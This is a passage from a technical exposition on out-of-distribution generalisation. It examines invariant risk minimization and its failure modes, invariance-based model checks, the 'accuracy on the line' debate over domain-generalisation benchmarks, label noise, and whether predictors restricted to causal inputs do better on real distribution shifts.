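In the three-variable model, a representation that keeps only X1 satisfies the constraint because the best weight is 1 in both environments. A representation that keeps only X2 violates it, because the best weight is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, but its predictions are poor, so the first part of the objective rules it out. For squared error, the constraint requires the expected outcome given the features to be the same in every environment. The noise may vary between environments, as in the IRM definition of validity.

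This objective is hard to optimise because checking the constraint requires solving a separate optimisation problem in every environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They let f be the whole predictor, multiply its output by a number w, and measure how steeply the loss changes at w = 1. Training then minimises

the sum over environments of R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)²,

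where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is not zero, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment, so the final rule is not the best one there.

For example, the ERM predictor for the two environments has weights of 1/16 and 15/16. The slope of its squared error at w = 1 is about 0.59 for s = 10 and −0.59 for s = 20. Its predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. ERM does not detect the problem because the slopes cancel in the pooled data, but the penalty squares them before adding them, which prevents the cancellation.

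For a general linear predictor f = aX1 + bX2, the slope is

2 × (s × [(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b²).

This can be zero for two different values of s only if b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The choice a = 1 has the lower error, so the method approaches the causal predictor as λ grows, but only slowly, because a small weight on the thermometer adds very little to the penalty. Even at λ = 1,000,000, the best weight on X2 is about 0.026.

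### The linear theorem and the Colored MNIST result

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments can extend to all environments. They assume that Y is a linear function of some hidden variables Z1 plus noise independent of Z1. The observed inputs are a linear mixture of Z1 and other variables Z2, which may be correlated with that noise. The theorem requires no causal graph, and the inputs need not be causes of Y.

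Let d be the number of inputs and r the number of independent features that the representation keeps. If a representation satisfies the constraint in at least

d − r + d/r

training environments, the resulting predictor is invariant in every environment. The training environments must also differ enough from one another, so that each new one rules out further predictors. Almost all sets of environments meet this requirement, but two random halves of the same data set do not.

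For the three-variable model, with d = 2 and r = 1, the formula gives three environments, although two are enough. For an image of 14 by 14 pixels with two colour channels, d is 392, and the formula gives 783 environments for a single feature and 422 for ten. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they have no such theorem for nonlinear representations.

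The main nonlinear experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* used Colored MNIST. In the training environments, IRM was 70.8% accurate, about 17 points below ERM and close to the 73.5% of the network trained on grey images. In the test environment, IRM did much better than ERM, with 66.9% accuracy against 17.1%. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the experimenters chose the settings for IRM, including λ, partly by accuracy in the test environment. They did not tune ERM this way, and a developer preparing for unknown conditions would have no such environment to tune on.

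The same paper repeated the experiment using squared error and 100 random choices of settings. IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM overall, but the network with the best training objective did notably worse on the test environment than a rule that always predicts zero. The Colored MNIST result therefore shows that IRM can find a nearly invariant predictor, but not that a developer could have recognised it from the training data.

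### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model with two kinds of Gaussian features. Some have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the distribution of the others, called environmental features, varies. They prove that if the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, under mild conditions, a predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's invariance constraint and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor.

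The construction combines unstable features into a stable one. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a shape score averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels in every environment. Two background features, greenness and cloud cover, also differ between cows and camels. Within each group of animals, the features are independent and each has a variance of 1.

| Environment | Average greenness (cows; camels) | Average cloud cover (cows; camels) | Average sum (cows; camels) |
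|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 2; −2 | 1; −1 | 3; −3 |
| Second training | 1; −1 | 2; −2 | 3; −3 |
| Test | −2; 2 | −1; 1 | −3; 3 |

Greenness and cloud cover each relate to the label differently in the two training environments, but their sum relates to it in the same way in both. A classifier that uses the shape and this sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint. It is 99% accurate in both training environments, compared with 84% for shape alone, so IRM selects it. In the test environment, its accuracy falls to 7%.

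A third training environment in which both background features average 1 for cows and −1 for camels would show that the sum is not invariant, because the best weight on it would change. But each additional background feature requires another environment, and photographs have far more background features than any developer has environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and be more accurate in training than the best invariant predictor. In the example, the sum alone is 98% accurate in training and 2% accurate in the test environment.

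### A predictor that changes its rule away from the training data

With nonlinear representations, more environments may not help unless they cover the test conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor by drawing a ball around the typical environmental features of each label in each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and the same features as the ERM solution outside them.

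In high dimensions, nearly all the training examples lie inside the balls. With 100 environmental features and a squared radius of twice the average squared distance from the centre, the paper's bound implies that at most about 4 in a million training examples lie outside. The penalty is therefore tiny, and this predictor can't be distinguished from the best invariant one using a sample of realistic size. But if the environmental features in the test are far enough from those seen in training, nearly all the test examples fall outside the balls. The predictor then makes the same mistakes as ERM, and if the associations are reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

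The proof shows that such a predictor exists and achieves a nearly optimal objective value, but not that training a neural network would produce it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* notes that the construction depends on environments that hardly overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorise them. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, every environment contains red and green versions of all the digits. Even so, the construction shows that a low penalty is weak evidence about how a predictor will perform on a test distribution far from the training environments.

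### Errors that cancel in the penalty

The practical penalty can also be zero for a predictor that violates the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with a simplified Colored MNIST with only four possible inputs. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, and the colour matches it 80% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second.

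The table compares the true average label with the predictions of three rules when the shape indicates 1. (When it indicates −1, all the signs are reversed.)

| | Colour indicates 1 | Colour indicates −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True average, first environment | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| True average, second environment | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Practical penalty, very large λ | 0.956 | 0.294 |

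In both environments, the last predictor's predictions are too high when shape and colour agree and too low when they disagree. The penalty measures only whether scaling *all* the predictions by the same number would reduce the error. Because the two kinds of mistake balance exactly, no scaling reduces the error, and the penalty is zero. This predictor has a lower training error than the rule based on shape, so the practical version of IRM selects it.

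The practical method's predictor depends on colour even more than ERM's does. If the colour matches the label only 10% of the time in the test environment, its loss (half the squared error) is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the rule based on shape. All three rules still classify by shape and are right 90% of the time, so counting errors alone would not distinguish them. Adding more training environments of the same kind would not help, because the practical method would choose the same predictor as long as the colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in each.

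The failure was milder in real networks. On a version of Colored MNIST with these probabilities, networks trained with the practical penalty had about the same test loss as those trained with ERM.

Sampling error is a further difficulty because two finite samples almost never have exactly the same best rule, so a very strong penalty can leave only the rule that always predicts zero. In the paper's example with three environments, shifting the probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error was enough to produce this result. A weaker penalty tolerates sampling error but also some dependence on colour, and the paper identifies no principled way to choose λ from the training data.

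### Guarantees for environments nobody has seen

All these methods need some reason to expect that a relation that held in the training environments will hold in the next one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves a result of this kind for inputs and outcomes with finitely many values. If their probabilities are an analytic (very smooth) function of some parameter, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant for every value of the parameter. In Colored MNIST, the parameter is the share of flipped colours. The result does not cover changes that the parameter doesn't describe, such as adding a third colour. If the function is merely continuous, even infinitely many environments from one part of the parameter's range may not be enough.

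A relation can also look stable because of a coincidence that all the training environments share. The following example is adapted from one by Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*. All the noise terms have variance 1, and b is a number that differs between environments:

- X1 = noise.
- X2 = X1 + noise.
- X3 = bX2 − 2bX1 + noise.
- Y = X2 + X3 + noise.

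The parents of Y are X2 and X3. But X2 and X3 are uncorrelated whatever the value of b, so the slope of Y on X2 alone is always 1. A thousand such environments would suggest that X2 is enough for an invariant rule. If an intervention removes the effect of X1 on X3, the slope becomes 1 + b.

Parulekar and colleagues deal with such coincidences by offering a weaker guarantee. They assume a linear causal model in which the training and test interventions are random draws from the same distribution, so a coincidence that held in every training environment will probably hold in the next one. To be confident that approximate invariance will carry over to a share 1 − δ of new environments, a developer needs a number of training environments at most proportional to n⁴/δ, where n is the number of inputs. Doubling the number of inputs multiplies this bound by 16, but much smaller bounds hold for some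 restricted kinds of intervention.

This guarantee may suit a company that expects its next hospital to resemble the previous ones. It does not cover an unusual intervention that a tester chooses deliberately, because that intervention is not a random draw from the same distribution. More recent work on small samples has a similar gap. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) derives an error bound that includes the distance between the training and test distributions, which nobody can measure during training.

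### Checking a model after training

ICP and IRM look for a new predictor, but a tester usually has to examine one that already exists. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a measure for this purpose. It requires data from at least three environments but no access to the model's internal workings:

1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. In each of the other environments, replace the values of one input with random values of that input from the reference environment, and record the average absolute change in the model's predictions.
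3. Divide the variance of these averages across environments by their squared mean.

Suppose the environments are weather stations with the same distribution of altitudes, but their thermometers read 0, 1 and 3 degrees too high. Replacing the altitudes changes the predictions by the same amount at each station, so altitude scores zero. Replacing the readings changes the predictions more at stations with larger offsets, so the reading scores above zero.

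Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the score separates causal from spurious inputs if and only if the environments shift only the averages of the spurious inputs and these shifts are not all equally far from the reference. In simulations with at least five environments and large enough shifts, the score separated them perfectly. On real bicycle-rental data, it recovered six of eight causal inputs.

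The distribution of the causal inputs must not change, which is a much stronger requirement than that the mechanism for Y stay the same. If one station is in the mountains and two are on the coast, altitude also gets a positive score. In the bicycle data, the average temperature differed by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between environments, so temperature would tend to get a positive score whether or not warm weather makes people cycle.

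For a linear model, the score also does not depend on how much weight the model gives an input, as long as the weight is not zero. Vlontzos and colleagues see this as an advantage because the score can reveal a spurious input even if its weight is small. But the score therefore mainly measures how the inputs differ between environments, not how heavily the model relies on them. A tester would need a separate measure, such as the size of the changes recorded in the second step, to judge whether the dependence matters.

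The new measure, ICP and IRM can give different results on the same data because they respond to different patterns of shift. If spurious inputs shift by 1, −1 and 0 in three environments and the last is the reference, the first two are equally far from it. The new measure then misses the problem, but Vlontzos and colleagues show that ICP and IRM detect it. For shifts of −1, 1 and 1, the new measure detects the problem and IRM does not. If none of the methods detects a problem, the environments may have the wrong pattern of shifts to reveal one.

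### Choosing a test from what the environments show

A tester might use these methods to decide what to change in a test by finding the inputs whose relation with Y varies between environments, labeling them spurious, and shifting them further. This is sensible because a relation that has changed once may well change again, but it can miss the most important test.

In the two environments that differed only in the variance of altitude, the thermometer worked equally well, so the regression on X1 and X2 together is the same in both. It is also much more accurate than the regression on X1 alone, so IRM chooses it. A tester who trusted this result would regard the combination of altitude and reading as stable and would have no reason to test the predictor with a broken thermometer. Yet a stuck thermometer raises the predictor's error from 0.91 to 18.3. The thermometer's mechanism never changed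 between the environments, so they contained no information about what happens when it does.

ICP is more conservative in this example because it returns only X1. But an input that ICP leaves out may still be a cause of Y that the method failed to identify. A tester who treated every omitted input as spurious would therefore disturb some real causes of Y. The test can still be valid, as long as the tester records new outcomes instead of keeping the old ones.

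The assumption that nothing has changed the mechanism of Y is harder to check. Suppose that Y causes X in the earlier example, where both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A second data set comes from an archive that discarded many records with extreme values of X, which reduces the variance of X to 0.25. Selecting records by X does not change the distribution of Y given X, so the best prediction of Y is 0.8X in both data sets, with the same residual variance of 0.36. The variance of Y, however, falls to 0.52. ICP therefore rejects the empty set, accepts X and returns X as a cause of Y. IRM also produces the rule 0.8X. But if someone sets X at random, this rule fails, as it did before.

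These two data sets look exactly like the result of a valid intervention on a cause. If X did cause Y and the second environment simply had less variation in X, every number would be the same. A tester can distinguish the two cases only by knowing how the archive chose its records. Specifically, the tester needs to know whether the selection followed Peters and colleagues' rule for splitting data, which forbids splitting on Y or anything that Y affects. A tester can follow that rule when making the split but may not know whether the people who collected the data did so.

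Using the same environments to train a model and to choose its test creates another problem. If IRM has removed the model's dependence on every input that varied between them, the model will probably pass a test that shifts those inputs further. Passing is useful evidence that the training worked, but not that the model can handle changes in mechanisms that have stayed the same so far. A tester can look for those weaknesses by listing the mechanisms that could change in use, such as the thermometer, the testing policy or the camera, and checking which of them differed between the training environments. Testing the others requires a deliberate intervention or a new environment.

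## Whether existing benchmarks apply the right shifts

Most developers download a *benchmark*, a public data set with a fixed training/test split and scoring method, instead of building a shifted test themselves. In a typical OOD benchmark, the training data are photographs from some cameras, or scans from some hospitals, and the test data come from the others. Whoever made the split usually knew where each example came from, but not which associations would change between the sources. The test data can therefore differ from the training data in many ways while a spurious feature still predicts the label as well as it did in training.

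### Ordinary training and accuracy on the line

*Domain generalisation* is the task of training on several environments to predict well in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms for this task on seven data sets. Its testbed, DomainBed, tested every algorithm under the same conditions, including the same three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the state of the art on all seven data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. That criticism applies to IRM's Colored MNIST result, because the experimenters chose IRM's settings partly by test accuracy.

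*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that various studies suggest no specialised method consistently beats ERM on DomainBed or on WILDS, a second suite with ten real-world data sets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that networks pretrained on other images may already have absorbed information about DomainBed's supposedly unseen test data.

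Further evidence is that models that are more accurate on held-out data from the training distribution also tend to be more accurate OOD. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) credits Miller and colleagues with first demonstrating this pattern, called *accuracy on the line*, in 2021.

To look for accuracy on the line, researchers convert each model's in-distribution and OOD accuracies to z-scores and plot one against the other, with one point per model. The conversion uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The formal definition requires a number a such that, for every model, the in-distribution z-score is within a small distance ε of a times the OOD z-score. If a is negative, models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, and the pattern is called accuracy on the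 inverse line. In practice, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line and one below −0.3 as accuracy on the inverse line.

If spurious features did much harm in these tests, the models that exploited them most would have higher training accuracy but lower OOD accuracy. A rising line therefore suggests that either the models do not rely on spurious features or relying on them does not lower OOD accuracy much in these tests.

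### When a shift exposes a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. They call a test set *misspecified* if it is meant to measure robustness to spurious correlations but does not shift them in a way that hurts models that rely on them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states in words one such condition, that the association between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse OOD or become much weaker relative to the noise.

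A small model shows why a moderate weakening is not enough. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels using a shape score and a background score. As in Colored MNIST, the label depends on the shape with some noise, and the background depends on the label. The shape score averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels. The background score averages m for cows and −m for camels, with m = 2 in training. Within each kind of animal, the scores are independent and have a variance of 1. A model adds k times the background score to the shape score and answers "cow" if the total is positive. The z-score of its accuracy is then

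(1 + km)/√(1 + k²).

| Weight on background (k) | Training, m = 2 | Weaker link, m = 1 | No link, m = 0 | Reversed link, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| Correlation with training z-scores | – | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.95 |

All three tests are valid interventions, because they change only the mechanism of the background. But halving the strength of the link leaves the background useful, and the four models stay close to a rising line. The model with k = 2 does worse than the shape alone only if m falls below about 0.62. More noise can have the same effect, but if m stays at 2, the variance of the background score has to rise from 1 to more than 6.

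The pattern also depends on which models are in the plot. Suppose every model has k = 1, and the models differ only in how well they measure shape, so that the average shape score for cows is q. With the reversed background, the z-scores are (q + 2)/√2 in training and (q − 1)/√2 in the test, so all the points lie exactly on a rising line. Yet the model with q = 1 falls from 98.3% accuracy to 50%, while it would have stayed at 84.1% if it ignored the background. The formal definition covers every model, but a plot can include only models that someone has trained. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found other patterns on some real data sets by using a more diverse selection of models.

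The training data matter as well, because the same test environment can be severe for one training set and mild for another. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to the usual three in Colored MNIST, one of which reverses the link between colour and label. When the new environment had the usual link, the worst accuracy across environments remained far below the median, but it came much closer when the new environment's link was also reversed.

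### The audit and natural interventions

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD data sets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. The data came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work by Stanford HAI, which partly funded it. The later study by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reports correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 for seven test sets, most of them from the same two suites. One of the seven is the camera-trap collection, in which Beery and colleagues found that error rates more than doubled at new locations, so a strong positive correlation can accompany a large loss of accuracy.

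Stanford HAI's example of a harmful shift comes from a 2019 study of collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube does well on such data but can miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A test set from another hospital with the same practices would not reveal this problem, because its X-rays would also show the tubes.

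Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for *natural interventions*, such as a pandemic, to find better tests. An outside event can break an association that stays much the same from one hospital to the next. For example, a laboratory order stops being evidence of disease if a hospital starts testing everyone it admits during a pandemic.

However, a natural intervention is not always valid. A pandemic also adds a new cause of pneumonia. If pneumonia is the outcome and the graph omits the new infection, the relation between pneumonia and its recorded parents changes too. A tester could avoid this by choosing an outcome that the infection does not affect, such as a broken wrist, or by recording the infection as a parent.

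There is also a case for keeping the benchmarks that show accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention the view that a correlation which holds in aggregate is not spurious. A rising line is useful to a developer who expects future hospitals to resemble those in the benchmark, because the most accurate model in training will probably be the best choice at those future hospitals. The line is poor evidence about a hospital where such a correlation fails, and a benchmark chosen because it lacks the line cannot show how common such hospitals are.

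### Subsets on which better models do worse

Averaging accuracy over a whole test set can also conceal a harmful shift. Suppose three models are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate in training. At a new camera location, they classify 60%, 75% and 90% of daylight images correctly, but 50%, 40% and 30% of infrared ones. If half the test images are infrared, the overall accuracies are 55%, 57.5% and 60%, in the same order as in training. The order reverses only when more than 60% of the images are infrared.

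Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues look for such subsets with a method called OODSelect, which doesn't need to know in advance what the images have in common:

1. Train many models on the same data and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. For a chosen subset size, search for the examples that make the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy as low as possible.
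4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

Checking every subset would take far too long, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, penalises any difference between the total weight and the chosen subset size, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The search uses 60% of the models, with 20% kept for choosing among the results and 20% for the final measurement. The models ranged from old image networks such as AlexNet to vision transformers, with 710 to 4,200 models per data set.

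The table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report for each test set with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models have less influence on it.

| Test set | Correlation, full set | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
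| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (tumours) | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (objects in photographs) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 (tumours) | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (objects in sketches) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

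Random subsets of these sizes all had strongly positive correlations. The evidence is much stronger for some data sets than for others. For hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may account for the negative value listed beside it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers do not change their findings, but that is hard to accept for these two data sets.

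They could describe the contents of some subsets. In the camera-trap data, the selected images typically showed partly hidden bobcats or came from an infrared camera, while the excluded ones typically showed bobcats in daylight in the centre of the frame. In the chest X-rays, the share of scans without any abnormality was similar in the subset (39%) and the full test set (38%). But the subset had a larger share of patients with certain conditions of the lung lining (68% against 61%) and a different share with support devices.

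Automatic descriptions were less convincing. Language and vision models generated "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, whose test images are sketches, and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, whose classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are inconsistent and don't capture the associations between features and labels.

They also tried selecting the images furthest from the training images according to CLIP, a model that compares images and text. The correlation on those subsets was often positive. Images can look very different from the training data and still preserve the association that a model relies on.

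### Whether the subsets contain wrong labels

Selecting examples by which models classify them correctly could select mislabelled examples. On a two-class task, a model that classifies 90% of examples correctly will agree with only 10% of wrong labels, and a model that classifies 70% correctly will agree with 30%. Accuracy on a subset of mislabelled examples is therefore perfectly negatively correlated with accuracy on correctly labelled ones, even if no model uses a spurious feature.

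A subset can form an inverse line even if most of its labels are correct. If 10% of its labels are wrong and every model classifies the other 90% correctly, models with true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% on the mislabelled examples score 93%, 92% and 91% on the whole subset. The correlation is still −1, because it does not depend on the size of the differences. So the finding that 77% of the chest X-rays form an inverse line does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients. The slope of the line would be more informative than the size of the subset.

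Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues made several checks:

- **New models.** The negative correlations also appeared for models left out of the search. For the chest X-rays, they appeared even when those models came from different architecture families, though more weakly.
- **Overlap.** Subsets of different sizes, which the method chose independently, shared more examples than arbitrary subsets would.
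- **The hardest examples.** The examples that the most models misclassified generally had correlations near zero, so general difficulty alone does not produce the inverse line.

The first two checks make it unlikely that the subsets are accidents of a particular group of models. But neither can rule out mislabelling, because a wrong label is wrong for every model. The third check is more relevant to mislabelling, and its results are mixed. The correlation on the hardest examples fell to −0.44 for the chest X-rays and −0.51 for hospital 5, where the rank correlation reached −0.74. For many of the smallest subsets the correlation was exactly zero, presumably because every model failed on every example, leaving no differences between models to correlate.

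*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives independent evidence that what looks like a harmful background can be a second object that the model has named correctly. It sorts the images in each class of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by how strongly they show a spurious cue. In some classes, models were more than 20 percentage points less accurate when the cue was strong. In those classes, 42% of the images with a strong cue contained several objects, compared with 8% of those with a weak cue. When an image contains several objects, its official label is often only one of the possible answers.

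The training chest X-rays come from four collections and the test X-rays from a fifth. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention that the four training collections differ in their annotation guidelines. If the fifth also labels borderline cases differently, a model that has learned the training guidelines well will be marked wrong on those cases more often than a model that has learned them badly. Such a difference in labeling would change the outcome's mechanism and make the test invalid.

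### Label noise in the training data

Sanyal and colleagues show that wrong labels in the *training* data can also reverse the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. They trained networks on Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but the correlation turned negative when many were.

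They repeated the experiment with more than 400 models trained on satellite images of 30 kinds of object, where the object was associated with the region of the world. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and the networks fitted all the labels, the line sloped downward. It sloped upward when the labels were clean. The upward trend remained, but was weaker, when the labels were noisy and early stopping or other limits kept the networks from fitting them all. The spurious association therefore did not reverse the line without label noise, and other experiments suggested that noise alone was not enough either.

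In their theory, a few *signal features* determine the label, and the shift affects only the others, the *nuisance features*. Small dependencies on many nuisance features can add up. Suppose a linear classifier gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1 each, and the shift lowers each feature by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's score falls by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so an example that originally scored 2 almost certainly ends up below zero. With 20 such features, the average fall is only 1, and the same example ends up below zero about 1% of the time. To fit wrong labels, a classifier has to distinguish the mislabeled examples from the rest, and it can use the nuisance features to do so. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger training sets always improved in-distribution accuracy, but they reduced OOD accuracy when some labels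 were wrong.

These results make both rising and falling lines harder to interpret. The line can rise even when the training data contain a spurious association that is weaker in the test data. A falling line may depend on label noise that a developer could clean up or avoid fitting.

The Colored MNIST test also makes two changes at once, weakening the link between colour and label and removing the label noise. Removing the noise changes the expected label for a given shape, so the test is invalid under both definitions. If a quarter of the training labels are wrong, removing the noise alone raises the accuracy of a perfect shape rule from 75% to 100%. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the cleaner labels instead of the colours.

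### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that benchmarks often rank training methods differently, which they would not do if they all measured robustness to spurious features in general. The method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in different contexts, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated overall.

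They propose three requirements for a benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that test similar things should rank methods similarly. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they train one model by ERM and another with extra weight on small groups. Their measure, K, is the logarithm of how much better the second model explains the labels in the worst group. A high K means that the spurious association accounts for much of the difficulty.

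K is 2.39 for a benchmark of celebrity photographs, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.80 for Colored MNIST and −0.47 for NICO++. The value for NICO++ suggests that something other than the spurious association makes it hard, which would explain why different methods do best on it. As a check, Bell and colleagues made a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32. ImageNetBG, which they also examined, met none of the three requirements, and an ERM model's accuracy barely differed between its groups.

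They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already sorted benchmarks into two groups by the kind of shift that dominates them, and found that algorithms with strengths on one kind had limitations on the other. Stanford HAI, reporting the recommendations of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues in 2025, likewise warns that averaging scores across data sets can hide important differences. An average over Waterbirds and NICO++, for example, would not show how well a method does on either one.

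### Judging a ready-made test set

A tester can combine these findings with the conditions for a valid intervention in three steps.

The tester should plot models that differ in how much they use the suspected feature. It helps to include one model that gets only that feature as input and one that gets everything but that feature, such as a classifier trained on backgrounds and another trained on cropped animals. The tester should check the slope and the drop from training accuracy as well as the correlation.

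The tester should specify which mechanism changed between the training and test sets, because "a new hospital" is too vague. This requires measuring the association between the suspected feature and the label in both sets, for instance by comparing the share of patients with a collapsed lung who have a chest tube. If that share is 80% in both sets, and the share of other patients with tubes is also the same in both, the test cannot show whether reliance on tubes does harm.

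**Checking that the outcome's mechanism did not change** means finding out who labelled the examples, what instructions they followed, and how the examples were selected. If the answers differ between the training and test data, the same experts can relabel a random sample from each without knowing which is which. If they disagree with the official labels more often in one sample, the labelling standard may have changed.

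The third step is necessary because valid and invalid tests can produce the same plot. The table compares two models from the earlier cows and camels example, the one that uses only shape and the one that has k = 2.

| Change in the test data | Valid? | Shape only | Shape and background | Direction of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker link to the background (m = 1) | Yes | 84.1% | 91.0% | Rising |
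| 10% of labels flipped at random | No | 77.3% | 89.0% | Rising |
| Reversed link to the background (m = −1) | Yes | 84.1% | 32.7% | Falling |
| All labels exchanged | No | 15.9% | 1.3% | Falling |

A tester who chose benchmarks only for their lack of accuracy on the line would accept one made by exchanging the labels. The tester can detect that this shift is invalid by checking the shape-only model, whose accuracy stays at 84.1% under a valid change to the background. But this check works only if the tester already knows that shape is the label's parent.

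A tester can use the same steps with a subset found by OODSelect. The method selects examples by whether models agree with their labels, so the selection depends on the outcome and is unlikely to be a valid intervention. The subset is better treated as a source of hypotheses. If it contains many infrared images, the tester can collect *all* the infrared images from that location, including those the models classify correctly, have someone check the labels, and test the models again.

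## Whether predictors built on causes do better on real shifts

When the permitted interventions on the inputs are severe enough, the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk, but this doesn't show how often such severe shifts occur in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024) investigated this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* with 16 datasets of real records, including surveys, school data and hospital data. For each dataset, they trained models on some groups of people or institutions and tested them on a different group. They found no task in which a model restricted to likely causes was more accurate on the new group than a model given every available input.

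### Sorting inputs without a graph

Nobody has a complete causal graph for diabetes or unemployment, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from an intensive care doctor. They called an input *causal* if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The *arguably causal* inputs are the causal inputs plus those that affect the outcome but may also respond to it, and those whose effect is plausible but uncertain. In five tasks they also identified *anti-causal* inputs, which are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

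For diabetes, the causal inputs are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body mass index (BMI), diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have reason to change their habits, and insulin can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, strokes and heart disease are anti-causal. The state and the year of the survey appear only in the full set of inputs.

The table describes four of the tasks. Its accuracies are approximate ranges that cover all the selections of inputs and a constant prediction.

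| Outcome | Test group | Causal / arguably causal / all inputs | Accuracy, training groups | Accuracy, test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Different racial groups | 4 / 17 / 25 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 11 / 21 / 26 | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |
| Income above $56,000 | People in New England | 4 / 15 / 23 | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 90–96% | 87–89% |

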